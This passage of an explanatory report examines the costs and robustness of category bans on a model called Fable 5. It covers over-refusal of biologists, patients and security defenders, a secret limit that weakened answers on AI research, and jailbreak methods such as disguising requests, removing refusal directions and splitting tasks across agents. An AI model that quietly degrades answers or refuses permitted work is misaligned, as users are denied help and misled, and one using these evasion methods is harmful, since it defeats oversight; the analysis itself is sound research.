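0.04 × 0.90 = 0.036, or 3.6%

The calculation doesn't work in reverse. These invented figures all give the same average.

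| Sessions about biology | Share of those blocked | Share of all sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 90% | 3.6% |
| 12% | 30% | 3.6% |
| 36% | 10% | 3.6% |

The effect on biologists ranges from hardly being able to use the model, in the first row, to an occasional nuisance, in the last. Anthropic's average also included its safeguards for cybersecurity and against distillation (copying the model's abilities), so the share due to biology must have been lower still.

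The independent testing firm Vals AI found the same effect when it scored Fable 5 with and without answers from the fallback model, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Counting every refusal as a failure lowered Fable 5's overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. At least 37% of those questions must therefore have gone to the fallback model, Opus 4.8.

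The average also depends on what counts as one use. Another testing firm, Artificial Analysis, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, most of them science questions. The testers behind Agents' Last Exam, which sets long tasks for AI agents, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35%. The two tests cover different subjects, but length probably matters as well, because a long task gives the safeguards more chances to trigger. If each step has probability *p* of triggering a block, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one block in *n* steps is

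1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each step has a 4% chance of being blocked, a ten-step task has about a 34% chance of being blocked at least once. This calculation assumes the steps are independent, which real steps aren't, since a task about proteins is likely to mention proteins throughout. Still, a block rate that seems tolerable for single questions can interrupt many longer tasks.

Single-question tests may also understate blocking in ordinary use. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the safety checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. A user can therefore trigger a block with a document they haven't opened, which can't happen when a tester sends only one short question.

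A session average can also improve without any change to the safeguards. Biologists whose questions keep falling back may stop choosing Fable 5. Biology then makes up a smaller share of sessions, which lowers the overall fallback rate. To show how much legitimate use a ban blocks, a developer would have to publish the share of requests it blocks within each subject.

### How far selectivity can vary

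Models from the same company can differ greatly in how well they tell dangerous biology from harmless biology. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, August 2026) reports a test of whether language models could screen protein sequences, the strings of letters that describe what a protein is made of. The test used 482 toxin sequences, chosen as safe stand-ins for agents of real concern, and 362 harmless ones. Three Claude models had to decide whether to allow each sequence, flag it for review or refuse it. Sometimes a model declined to make any judgment.

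| Model | Declined to judge a toxin | Declined to judge a harmless sequence | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | None |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.3% | 6.6% | 11.5 |

Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 declined a similar share of the toxins, but Sonnet 5 declined nearly six times as many harmless sequences. Measuring only toxin refusals would have made the two models look about equal, even though Sonnet 5 would have turned down far more requests from a researcher working with ordinary proteins.

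A model can decline to judge a sequence without recognising it as a toxin. Opus 4.8 flagged or refused only 28.1% of the toxin sequences it did judge, and Sonnet 5 only 2.4%. Haiku 4.5 judged every sequence and allowed all 482 toxins, often describing them as defensins, which are harmless immune system proteins. Many of the toxins do have a similar shape to defensins, so Haiku 4.5 often identified the structure roughly correctly but missed the danger.

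Ali and colleagues trained a specialised classifier on data from a protein model and set it to raise a false alarm on 8.0% of harmless sequences, the same rate as Opus 4.8 if its refusals count as alarms. The classifier caught 98.8% of the toxins, compared with 83.0% for Opus 4.8. Recognising a toxin from its sequence is a much narrower job than judging a conversation about biology, so a similar classifier couldn't simply replace Fable 5's. But the result shows that a developer who can define the danger precisely can catch more of it without blocking more harmless material.

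The figures need some caution because all three models came from Anthropic and the researchers ran each sequence only once. It is also unclear how many refusals came from the models themselves, since a usage-policy filter had blocked requests to Opus in an earlier round. More importantly, asking whether a sequence is dangerous is itself a safety task, and a company that makes DNA to order might ask this before filling an order. So even a refusal to judge a real toxin may have blocked legitimate work.

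### Harmful requests stopped for each harmless one blocked

Judging whether a ban is worthwhile requires knowing how many harmful requests it stops for each harmless one it blocks, and none of these studies measures that. Okonkwo and colleagues used only legitimate medical questions, so their work can show how much legitimate use the ban blocked but not how much harm it prevented. Anthropic's figure for sessions counts justified and mistaken blocks together.

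Test sets that contain both harmless and harmful prompts come closer, but the people who build them choose the mixture. In Jordan's figures, the classifiers on Opus 5 blocked 17.4% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts and 16.3% of the harmful StrongREJECT prompts. These similar rates don't show that the classifiers are useless, because the classifiers cover only a few subjects and the two sets contain different amounts of each. On another harmful set, HarmBench, they blocked 34.6%. In both harmful sets, Opus 5 itself refused most of the prompts the classifiers let through.

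The proportion of refusals that block harmless requests depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. In the protein test, Opus 4.8 declined 368 toxins and 24 harmless sequences, or about 15 toxins for each harmless one. Suppose only one sequence in 1,000 were a toxin, which is an invented figure but a more realistic kind of mixture. At the same refusal rates, Opus 4.8 would decline about 87 harmless sequences for each toxin it declined, and Sonnet 5 about 450.

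Anthropic could estimate the real ratio for Fable 5. The ratio depends only on the requests the ban blocked, so Anthropic wouldn't need to find the harmful ones that got through. It could take a random sample of blocked biology requests from the traffic it already keeps for 30 days, ask independent experts to label them, and publish how many looked harmful, harmless or impossible to classify. The last group might be large, given how hard it was to judge the intentions of the scientists in Anthropic's misuse report, but the labels would still put upper and lower limits on the ratio.

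Anthropic already tracks some errors. On a help page explaining which blocked requests it charges for, it says that as of September 2026 its false positive rates were lowest for biology, distillation and the development of advanced AI models. It gives no numbers, and because it defines false positives narrowly, the rate for biology can be low simply because the classifier's intended scope is wide.

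## Who bears the cost, and whether attackers do

The rule for weighing a miss against a wrong block uses a single figure for what a harmless user loses, but actual losses vary widely. A student whose biology question goes to a weaker model may not notice the difference, while a security team that gets a refusal during a break-in loses time it can't recover.

### People with health questions

Fable 5's first classifier often labelled patients' questions as biology, though patients rarely think of them that way. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* collects user complaints from June 2026. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, complained that the word "cancer" triggered the block. Another user reported a block in a session where they had typed only "hello!".

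Most people with such questions lost little if they got a fallback answer from Opus 4.8. Families of children with rare inherited diseases may have lost more. In the tests by Okonkwo and colleagues, Fable 5 almost always refused certain cases, including phenylketonuria and glutaric acidemia, in which a child's body can't properly break down parts of the protein in food.

Fable 5 refused 305 specialist exam questions, and for 39 of them it had written substantial clinical reasoning before the block took effect.

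None of this shows that a patient was harmed. Okonkwo and colleagues used test cases, and a doctor who got a refusal could have asked another model. Anthropic's August update removed most of the blocks on everyday health questions, so the loss for this group was mostly short-lived.

### People in distress

A refusal can harm someone who is considering suicide. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) puts the service's weekly users at 800 million, which would make about 1.2 million people. Ajmani and colleagues also collected written accounts from 53 US adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. These people often lacked access to a professional or didn't want to burden anyone they knew. A chatbot that tells them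 to talk to someone may be directing them to help they can't get or don't want to ask for.

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked what such refusals are like. They surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. One man had told a chatbot that alcohol tired him more as he got older. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He found this infantilising, and began to worry about who might use what he had told it. A woman said her first refusals made her feel ashamed, as if she had brought up something improper.

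The professionals rated the psychological effect of sample refusals slightly higher than users did, averaging 4.07 compared with 3.64 on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Both averages are close to neutral, and individual ratings varied widely. The samples also came from news stories and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences. Participants rated the long-term effects better than the short-term ones. One user, who lived ten minutes from a crisis centre, was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided it had been right.

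People without such a service nearby get less from a referral. Earlier research cited by Ajmani and colleagues found that helplines reduce immediate risk for callers, but that few people call when a website shows the number without context. One of Tang's participants was wary of the US crisis line because she worried about her privacy and because a call can bring police to the door. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) argues that developers designed these replies partly to limit their liability, and that a teenager who gets a stock referral on first admitting distress may not try again. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that distress from an abrupt refusal could raise the risk of physical harm that the refusal was meant to reduce. Both arguments are plausible, but interviews and examples can't show how often a refusal leaves someone less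 safe.

Answering too freely is also dangerous. People at risk often don't say so, and may ask only a factual question about means. According to *Between Help and Harm*, models tend to answer such questions neutrally and accurately, sometimes with instructions, even when they can correctly identify the message as a crisis. The model grok-4-fast was especially prone to adding a caution and then giving users what they asked for.

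*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models from five companies answered 30 questions about suicide. The researchers sent each question 100 times through each company's own website and 100 times through its API. Clinicians had already rated how risky it would be to answer each question directly.

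| Risk of answering directly | Direct answers, company's website | Direct answers, API |
|---|---|---|
| High | 48.4% | 80.1% |
| Very high | 4.6% | 24.8% |
| All questions | 62.2% | 77.4% |

Much of the caution therefore seems to come from the companies' websites rather than the models. A child who confides in a video game character may be talking to the same model without that protection. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5 had become worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm, and that the company largely fixed this by changing the standing instructions in its own app. Other companies that build on the model have to write their own instructions.

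A low rate of direct answers isn't always good. When a user mentioned suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, Cantor and colleagues counted a warm reply with a helpline number as direct. One of the replies they counted as indirect apologised for being unable to help with requests related to self-harm, then pointed to some resources.

A developer that blocks biology questions inconveniences some people to protect others. When it blocks conversations about suicide, the user it refuses is usually the person it means to protect, so if the refusal makes things worse for them, there may be no benefit to anyone else to offset the harm. The professionals in Tang's study described a more selective approach, in which a clinician asks whether the person has a plan, the means and the intention to carry it out, and does more as the answers become more worrying. A chatbot could try the same, but only if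 its safeguards let the conversation continue after the first alarming sentence.

### Working biologists

Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked on Fable 5 after August, so much of the burden still falls on biologists outside the verification scheme. By September, some of them could no longer avoid the restrictions by using a cheaper Claude model. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio noted in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) that Anthropic gave its new Opus 5.5 safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1.

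In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), the researcher Bede Constantinides complains that the blocks are erratic as well as strict. In one week, an Opus model refused to explain what a *k*-mer is (a run of DNA letters of a fixed length) but freely discussed the genomes of viruses that cause disease. Scientists can plan around a strict rule if it is predictable, but when blocks are erratic, nobody starting a long analysis knows whether the model will finish it. Constantinides advises keeping a second model ready.

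SecureBio's tests suggest that many of these blocks protected nobody. On 29 October, Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless or nearly harmless biology questions. A week later it answered 56.7%, while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. SecureBio's hazardous questions don't include every trick an attacker might try, so the change could have made the model less safe in ways the test missed. But the improvement for researchers was large, and it came from adjusting the safeguards on a model they were already using.

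### Security defenders

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and its security team had to work out what they had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first gave the logs to leading commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies those commercial models as Claude Opus and Fable.

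The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. Their analysis then took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own computers, the team did not have to send the stolen passwords and keys in the logs outside the company. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reported that the switch attracted more attention than the attack.

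David Bianco, of Cisco's security research group Talos, uses the episode as his main example in *The safety penalty* (2026), where he argues that defenders should have a model that won't refuse them. Talos sells help with security incidents, so it has an interest in persuading companies that they are unprepared. Bianco writes that the refusal delayed Hugging Face's response, but Hugging Face doesn't say by how much, and it denies that its experience is an argument against safeguards on commercial models. His more useful point is that Hugging Face could switch models quickly because its business is hosting models, whereas a hospital or a small manufacturer probably couldn't.

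Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 requests that student teams made to AI models while defending live systems against professional attackers in a US competition. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests about making a system harder to attack, 34.3% of those about analysing malware, and none of those about reading logs.

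Honest defenders can be refused more often if they tell the model that their work is authorised. Models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned permission or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the others. Students might have mentioned permission mainly when asking for something risky, so the researchers removed those mentions and sent the same requests again. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to associate claims of permission with jailbreaks, since attackers often make them too.

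The study used models from 2024, so its percentages are weak evidence about current ones. It also included no requests from attackers, so it can't show whether these refusals stopped any attacks. But the Hugging Face incident suggests that the underlying problem remained two years later. The problem arises because a defender has to paste in the attacker's own code.

### Speech that sounds suspicious to a filter

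Older systems often filtered messages by individual words, which harmed minorities most. Microsoft released a chatbot called Zo in late 2016, after users had taught its predecessor, Tay, to repeat racist abuse. The journalist Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin reported in Quartz in 2018 that Zo responded sympathetically when a user mentioned being bullied, but refused to discuss it if the user said the bullying was for being Muslim. Microsoft presumably meant to prevent abuse of Muslims, but the filter also blocked Muslims who were describing that abuse.

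Filtering training data has had the same effect. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined a large collection of web text whose creators had removed every page containing a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. Using software to guess each page's dialect, the researchers estimated that the filter removed 42% of pages in African American English but only 6.2% of those in white American English. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people.

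Modern classifiers consider whole sentences, which should prevent the crudest of these mistakes, but they can still misread an unfamiliar practice. When one participant interviewed by Tang and colleagues asked ChatGPT about ritual uses of a prayer, it replied that it couldn't break curses for her. She blamed Western assumptions about religion. That is one person's interpretation, but it points to a gap in most tests of over-refusal, which count how many harmless questions a model refuses without recording whose questions they are.

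### The hidden limit on AI research

Fable 5's most controversial safeguard was the hidden limit on help with building advanced AI, such as designing specialised chips or the systems that train large models. It affected far fewer people than the biology block.

In the system card, Anthropic said it might weaken answers without telling users. It could rewrite the prompt, steer the model's internal activity, or apply a small piece of extra training. According to the passage Willison reproduced, Anthropic expected this to affect 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

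The second figure makes the first less reassuring. If those organisations used Fable 5 about as much as other customers, and accounted for all the affected traffic, Anthropic would have weakened at least 30% of the answers they received. They may well have used it more than other customers, which would lower that share, but this was still a substantial restriction for an AI laboratory.

Anthropic's main reason for the limit was that Fable 5 might help other developers build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards, though it acknowledged that it was uncertain how serious this risk was. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical limit would stop the people most willing to break those terms. After the launch, a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the limit also helped protect the lead of the US and its allies in advanced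 chips and the software that runs them.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several of the researchers who objected within hours of the launch. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, noted that Anthropic would go on using its best model for its own AI research. In that case the frontier would keep advancing and Anthropic's lead would grow.

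Howard's objection is the hardest to answer because it applies to the limit itself, not only to the secrecy. A company worried about the pace of AI development could slow its own work first. Anthropic could reply that it trusts its own safeguards more than its rivals', but any company in its position would say that. Zvi was more forgiving, and thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep competitors from using its model this way, even if some of those reasons were commercial. He thought its serious mistake was doing it secretly.

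### Why secrecy made it worse

Users who are refused get no help, but they know to look elsewhere. If the answers are secretly weakened instead, users have no reason to doubt them. An engineer who asks how to spread a training run across thousands of chips might receive a poor design and spend weeks and a great deal of money on it. The engineer might then conclude that the whole approach doesn't work, and never learn that the advice was deliberately bad.

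Anthropic said the hidden safeguards had very few false positives, but users couldn't report mistakes they didn't know about, so nobody outside the company could have checked. The secrecy could also undermine trust among people the safeguards never affected. Once customers know that a model sometimes weakens its answers without telling them, they may wonder whether that explains any disappointing answer on a related subject.

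Anthropic explained the secrecy in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the warning stops, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could aim a hidden one more narrowly and release it sooner. This argument has some force, but a well-funded rival could detect the weakening by comparing Fable 5's answers with another model's or by testing the code. Honest users with no reason for suspicion would be less likely to check, so the secrecy might have fooled them rather than such a rival.

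In its apology on 10 June, Anthropic admitted that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It switched to a visible fallback, promised API users a reason for each refusal, and revised the system card the next day. It also warned that users might now see more false positives, so the added openness probably led to more blocks for some researchers with harmless questions. They were still better off than before, because they could see the block and use another model. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restrictions altogether.

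### Testing a model that sometimes isn't there

Independent testers help customers, researchers and governments judge what a model can do. Blocks make their work harder, even when visible. If testers count refusals as failures, they measure the safeguards along with the model. If they accept answers from a fallback model, their results reflect a mix of two models. If they drop the blocked questions, the remaining set may be easier or harder than the original.

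The choice can change a model's ranking, as it did in the medical tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed without a fallback. When its safeguards switched the work to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. Fable 5 was close behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the tasks it did alone, but two percentage points behind when the testers counted all the tasks.

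Testers could also miss a switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded switches in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so anyone who looked only at the answers would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. If Anthropic had kept its hidden limit on AI development, the limit would have weakened Fable 5 without switching models. A tester measuring Fable 5's ability to do AI research would have scored a weakened model without knowing it, and might have underestimated one of the abilities that worries safety researchers most.

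Some organisations couldn't test at all. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps its test of abstract reasoning secret so that developers can't train on it, declined to run its official evaluation because Anthropic would have kept the questions for 30 days. Testers also couldn't avoid the safeguards by using Mythos 5, because Anthropic hadn't released it to the public.

A result may also be out of date within days. Within a week, Opus 5.5 became much more willing to answer SecureBio's harmless questions, although its name didn't change. Between SecureBio's two tests of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of hazardous questions the model refused rose from 46% to 74%. Almost all the later refusals came from a block outside the model, which suggests that Google had added or tightened a filter. SecureBio now repeats its tests regularly, which is sensible but costly for small research groups.

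### The attacker's other options

Critics argue that category bans mostly burden people who obey the rules. An attacker can choose any model, including open-weight models, which run without a company's supervision. People have removed the refusal training from some of these. But a nurse or a bank's security analyst may have to use whatever model their employer has approved.

Differences between models strengthen this argument. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) found that 19 leading models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the same biology prompts. Three models didn't reliably refuse even the prompts that the researchers thought every model should refuse. An attacker needs only one permissive model, so if that model is capable enough, strict limits on the others won't help much.

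Some legitimate users are already switching to open models. techtipsy, the engineer whose security work Claude interrupted, used open models such as GLM 5.3 to confirm the flaw, help fix it and check that the fix worked. Bianco argues that open models have closed most of the reasoning gap that once made commercial models' safeguards worth tolerating. He also writes that state-backed attackers banned by AI companies moved to models they run themselves. He gives no measurements for either claim, and both support the case for the kind of preparation his employer sells.

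The Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence for this argument than it first appears. The company didn't know at first what had attacked it and suggested an open-weight model as one possibility. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's models, which, according to Bianco, were running with their safeguards removed for a test. The incident shows that safeguards can obstruct a defender while an attacker works without any, but not that criminals can do as much damage with open models.

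In September 2026, Constantinides and his colleague Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, compared several AI models. Quick asked them to research a way of removing human DNA from a patient's sample so that any microbial DNA is easier to read. The method uses saponin, a soap-like substance that breaks open human cells. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, and Quick graded the other models' answers.

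| Model | Score at high effort | Score at maximum effort | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75% | Not tested | $2.15 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 75% | 85% | $0.61 to $0.99 |
| GLM 5.3 (open) | 70% | 75% | $0.30 to $0.36 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro (open) | 70% | Not available | $0.07 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 60% | 85% | $0.04 to $0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Refused | Not tested | $0.02 |

For this question, a biologist could easily do without Opus 5.5. But the comparison used only one prompt, graded by the person who wrote it. DeepSeek's score changed by 25 points between its two attempts, more than the gap between Opus 5 and the best open model. The open models beat Opus 5 only at maximum effort, and Opus 5 wasn't tested at that setting. The task was to summarise published research, so the comparison can't show whether open models match Fable 5 at the laboratory design work Anthropic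 is most worried about.

### What a ban is worth when rivals catch up

Defenders of category bans can reply that a ban only has to deny attackers the uplift, meaning the extra help a model gives beyond the alternatives. Anthropic claimed in August that Fable 5's uplift was significant, writing that the model could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". If that is true, a ban achieves something even when an attacker switches to an open model, because the help they get there is worse.

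The cases in Anthropic's September misuse report offer some indirect support. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, describes two more of the five: a grant application for research on how chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity, and work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. These researchers could have downloaded an open model, but they got around Anthropic's regional controls to use Claude, which suggests they thought it was better or at least more convenient. Five cases can't show what most attackers do, but they are a reason to doubt that everyone a company blocks will go elsewhere.

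Such a ban becomes less valuable as other models improve. Suppose Fable 5's help with some task is worth 100 points to anyone who gets it, and the best open model's help is worth 60. If Fable 5 is blocked, an attacker who switches to the open model loses 40 points. Once the open model reaches 95, the attacker loses only 5. A loss that small would hardly matter for most kinds of misuse, but it might for a weapon that could kill millions.

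Honest users who can switch models lose the same 40 points at first and 5 later, so their loss shrinks along with the ban's benefit. Others can't switch, perhaps because their employer forbids other models or because they lack the skill to run one. If they get a refusal and have no fallback, they lose all 100 points however good the open models become. As the gap closes, the ban therefore protects the public less, while these users lose as much as before.

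Anthropic found the scientists in its report because they were using its service and it could search what they wrote. If a strict ban drives such people to models on their own computers, the company also loses the ability to see what they are doing.

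## Whether broad bans are easier or harder to get around

Some people who run into a ban try to get past it instead of switching to another model. The ban's width and depth both affect how hard this is, but critics often mix up the two when they call broad bans "blunt". Width is how much of a subject the ban covers. Depth is how far into the model the developer has built the ban, and so how much work it takes to remove.

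Fable 5's biology block in June 2026 covered almost all of biology, but it was a classifier placed around a model whose knowledge was left intact. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quoted Etay Maor, of the security company Cato Networks, who called such protections "speed bumps rather than barricades" because the capability is still there. Removing a subject from the training data targets the capability itself, and the developer can do it narrowly or broadly.

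How broad a ban is matters mostly against people who use the model through the company's service and have to fool its safeguards, while how deeply it is built into the model matters mostly against people who have the model's files and can alter them.

### How shallow trained refusal was

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) showed that refusal training often changed little beyond the first few words of an answer, leaving the rest almost unprotected. A model with no safety training looked about as safe as a trained one if its answers opened with a short refusal.

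*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that refusal depended on one pattern of activity inside the model. When the researchers suppressed this pattern, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to comply. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests. Only someone with access to a model's internals can do this, so open-weight models are more vulnerable to it than commercial ones.

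Neither weakness depends much on how broad the ban is. If a model were trained this way to refuse all of biology, its refusals would probably be as easy to remove as those of a model trained to refuse a few questions about weapons.

Later work complicated the second finding. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those on safety grounds and those for tasks the model can't do, and found a different internal direction for each. Removing one left other parts of the refusal mechanism in place. But strengthening any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more and over-refusing, so a developer can't count on making a model stricter about one subject without side effects.

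Researchers have also tried to make refusal last beyond the opening words. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal activity still shows clear signs of harmful content deep into an answer, and uses those signs to stop the answer partway. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before answering, which spreads the effect of the training over the whole assessment. The paper still describes current models' safety training as shallow, which suggests that such remedies aren't yet standard.

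The bigger change for commercial models was that companies stopped relying on trained refusal alone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that once developers added classifiers, a harmful request had to get past several systems instead of one.

### What stronger filters cost

Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers on examples generated from written rules. The version published in 2025 added 23% to the computation needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic. The January 2026 version refused far less and used about 3.5% as much computation as the older type of classifier. If the older type still added 23%, the new one would add less than 1%.

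*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes how Anthropic paid outsiders to attack several versions by trying to get detailed answers to eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic counted an attack as a serious flaw if it worked on more than five questions and produced at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Classifier design | Attempts | Serious flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
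|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older type, rebuilt for comparison | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| The same, in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| January 2026 version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

Having the filter read the question and answer together roughly halved both the rate of serious flaws and the share of traffic refused. The extra information made the filter harder to get around even though it blocked less, so a developer doesn't always have to widen a ban to strengthen it.

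The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 1.7 serious flaws, so finding only one could easily be luck. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the January version in an estimated 1,736 hours, but nobody in the paid programme found one for the two-stage version either. Experts outside the programme found one for the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

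An attacker who gets past a classifier may also get worse help from the model. Anthropic tested two successful attacks on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. The difference suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

Attacks have improved too. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, developed a much stronger attack method in February 2026. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. CNAS argues that developers facing attacks this strong often have to overcorrect by blocking harmless requests, and gives Fable 5 as its example.

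### Why width can help

A ban broader than necessary can work because disguising a request may not change it enough to escape the ban. In an invented example, a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and a disguise lowers any score by 0.5.

| Request | Score | Disguised score | Narrow ban, blocks 0.7 and above | Wide ban, blocks 0.3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous attack | 0.95 | 0.45 | Disguise works | Still blocked |
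| Routine defensive work | 0.50 | 0 | Allowed without a disguise | Disguise works |

Disguising a request in the same way gets a user help with the dangerous attack under the narrow ban, but only with routine work under the wide one. Anthropic uses this argument to justify its safety margin, and describes a breach as minor if it reaches only the margin.

A broad ban also makes cover stories less useful. A narrow filter has to separate dangerous virology questions from safe ones, so a plausible story about vaccine research may get a dangerous question through. A filter that blocks all of biology only has to detect the subject. Splitting a task into innocent-looking pieces is also less likely to work, because the broad filter blocks any piece that is recognisably about biology.

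None of this helps if a disguise hides the subject altogether. The example assumes that a disguise lowers every score by the same modest amount, but a better one could lower the dangerous request's score from 0.95 to 0.1 and get past both bans. A wide ban on one subject also doesn't protect against misuse in others. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that classifiers like Fable 5's may leave subjects outside the highest-risk ones open to misuse. It describes an espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which attackers avoided refusals and monitoring by spreading harmful tasks across a group of AI agents.

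### Fable 5's launch tests

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that an external bounty programme for Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. SC Media, citing the system card, reported that participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each limited to one task that was fairly simple and closer to legitimate work. A private programme with 2,000 submissions found none.

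Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that could take up to 400 turns and go back a step whenever a safeguard blocked it. It succeeded in 5.4% of attempts against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on more realistic ones.

The UK AI Security Institute got further than the bounty hunters. Within a few hours it had a jailbreak that worked on single requests about finding and exploiting software weaknesses. After about two days, it could get Fable 5 to take several malicious steps in a row, but not to complete a long attack. Anthropic called this progress towards a universal jailbreak. The institute cautioned that these were interim results from a short test, and that the time taken doesn't measure how Fable 5 compares with other models.

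The outside tester described earlier tried 30 publicly known techniques, and none worked. Together, the two results suggest that Fable 5's safeguards were good at stopping people who copy published methods but less good at stopping experts who develop their own.

Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to 0DIN, a company that collects them, still worked against Fable 5, compared with 91 against Opus 4.8 and 130 against Opus 4.7. The 11 is a minimum because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 before the testing was finished. The counts also don't measure how much harm each jailbreak could do.

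The improvement can't be attributed to the wider ban alone. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the safeguards, and it launched Fable 5 with new classifiers as well as a larger safety margin. To isolate the effect of the ban's width, Anthropic would have to attack the same classifier at both a narrow and a wide setting. The launch post also gives no comparable results for biology, the subject with the widest ban.

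### The June suspension

Fable 5 went offline three days after its launch because of what Anthropic considers a minor breach. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify a number of software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the weakness. According to CNAS, US officials received reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model, and the Commerce Department stepped in when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

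Anthropic received the department's order at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so everyone lost access to both models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the order. CNAS and the law firm Greenberg Traurig describe this use of export controls as the first of its kind.

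The administration said that the report of the breach came from a "highly credible trusted partner". But in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no details and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that this did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also pointed out that many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad.

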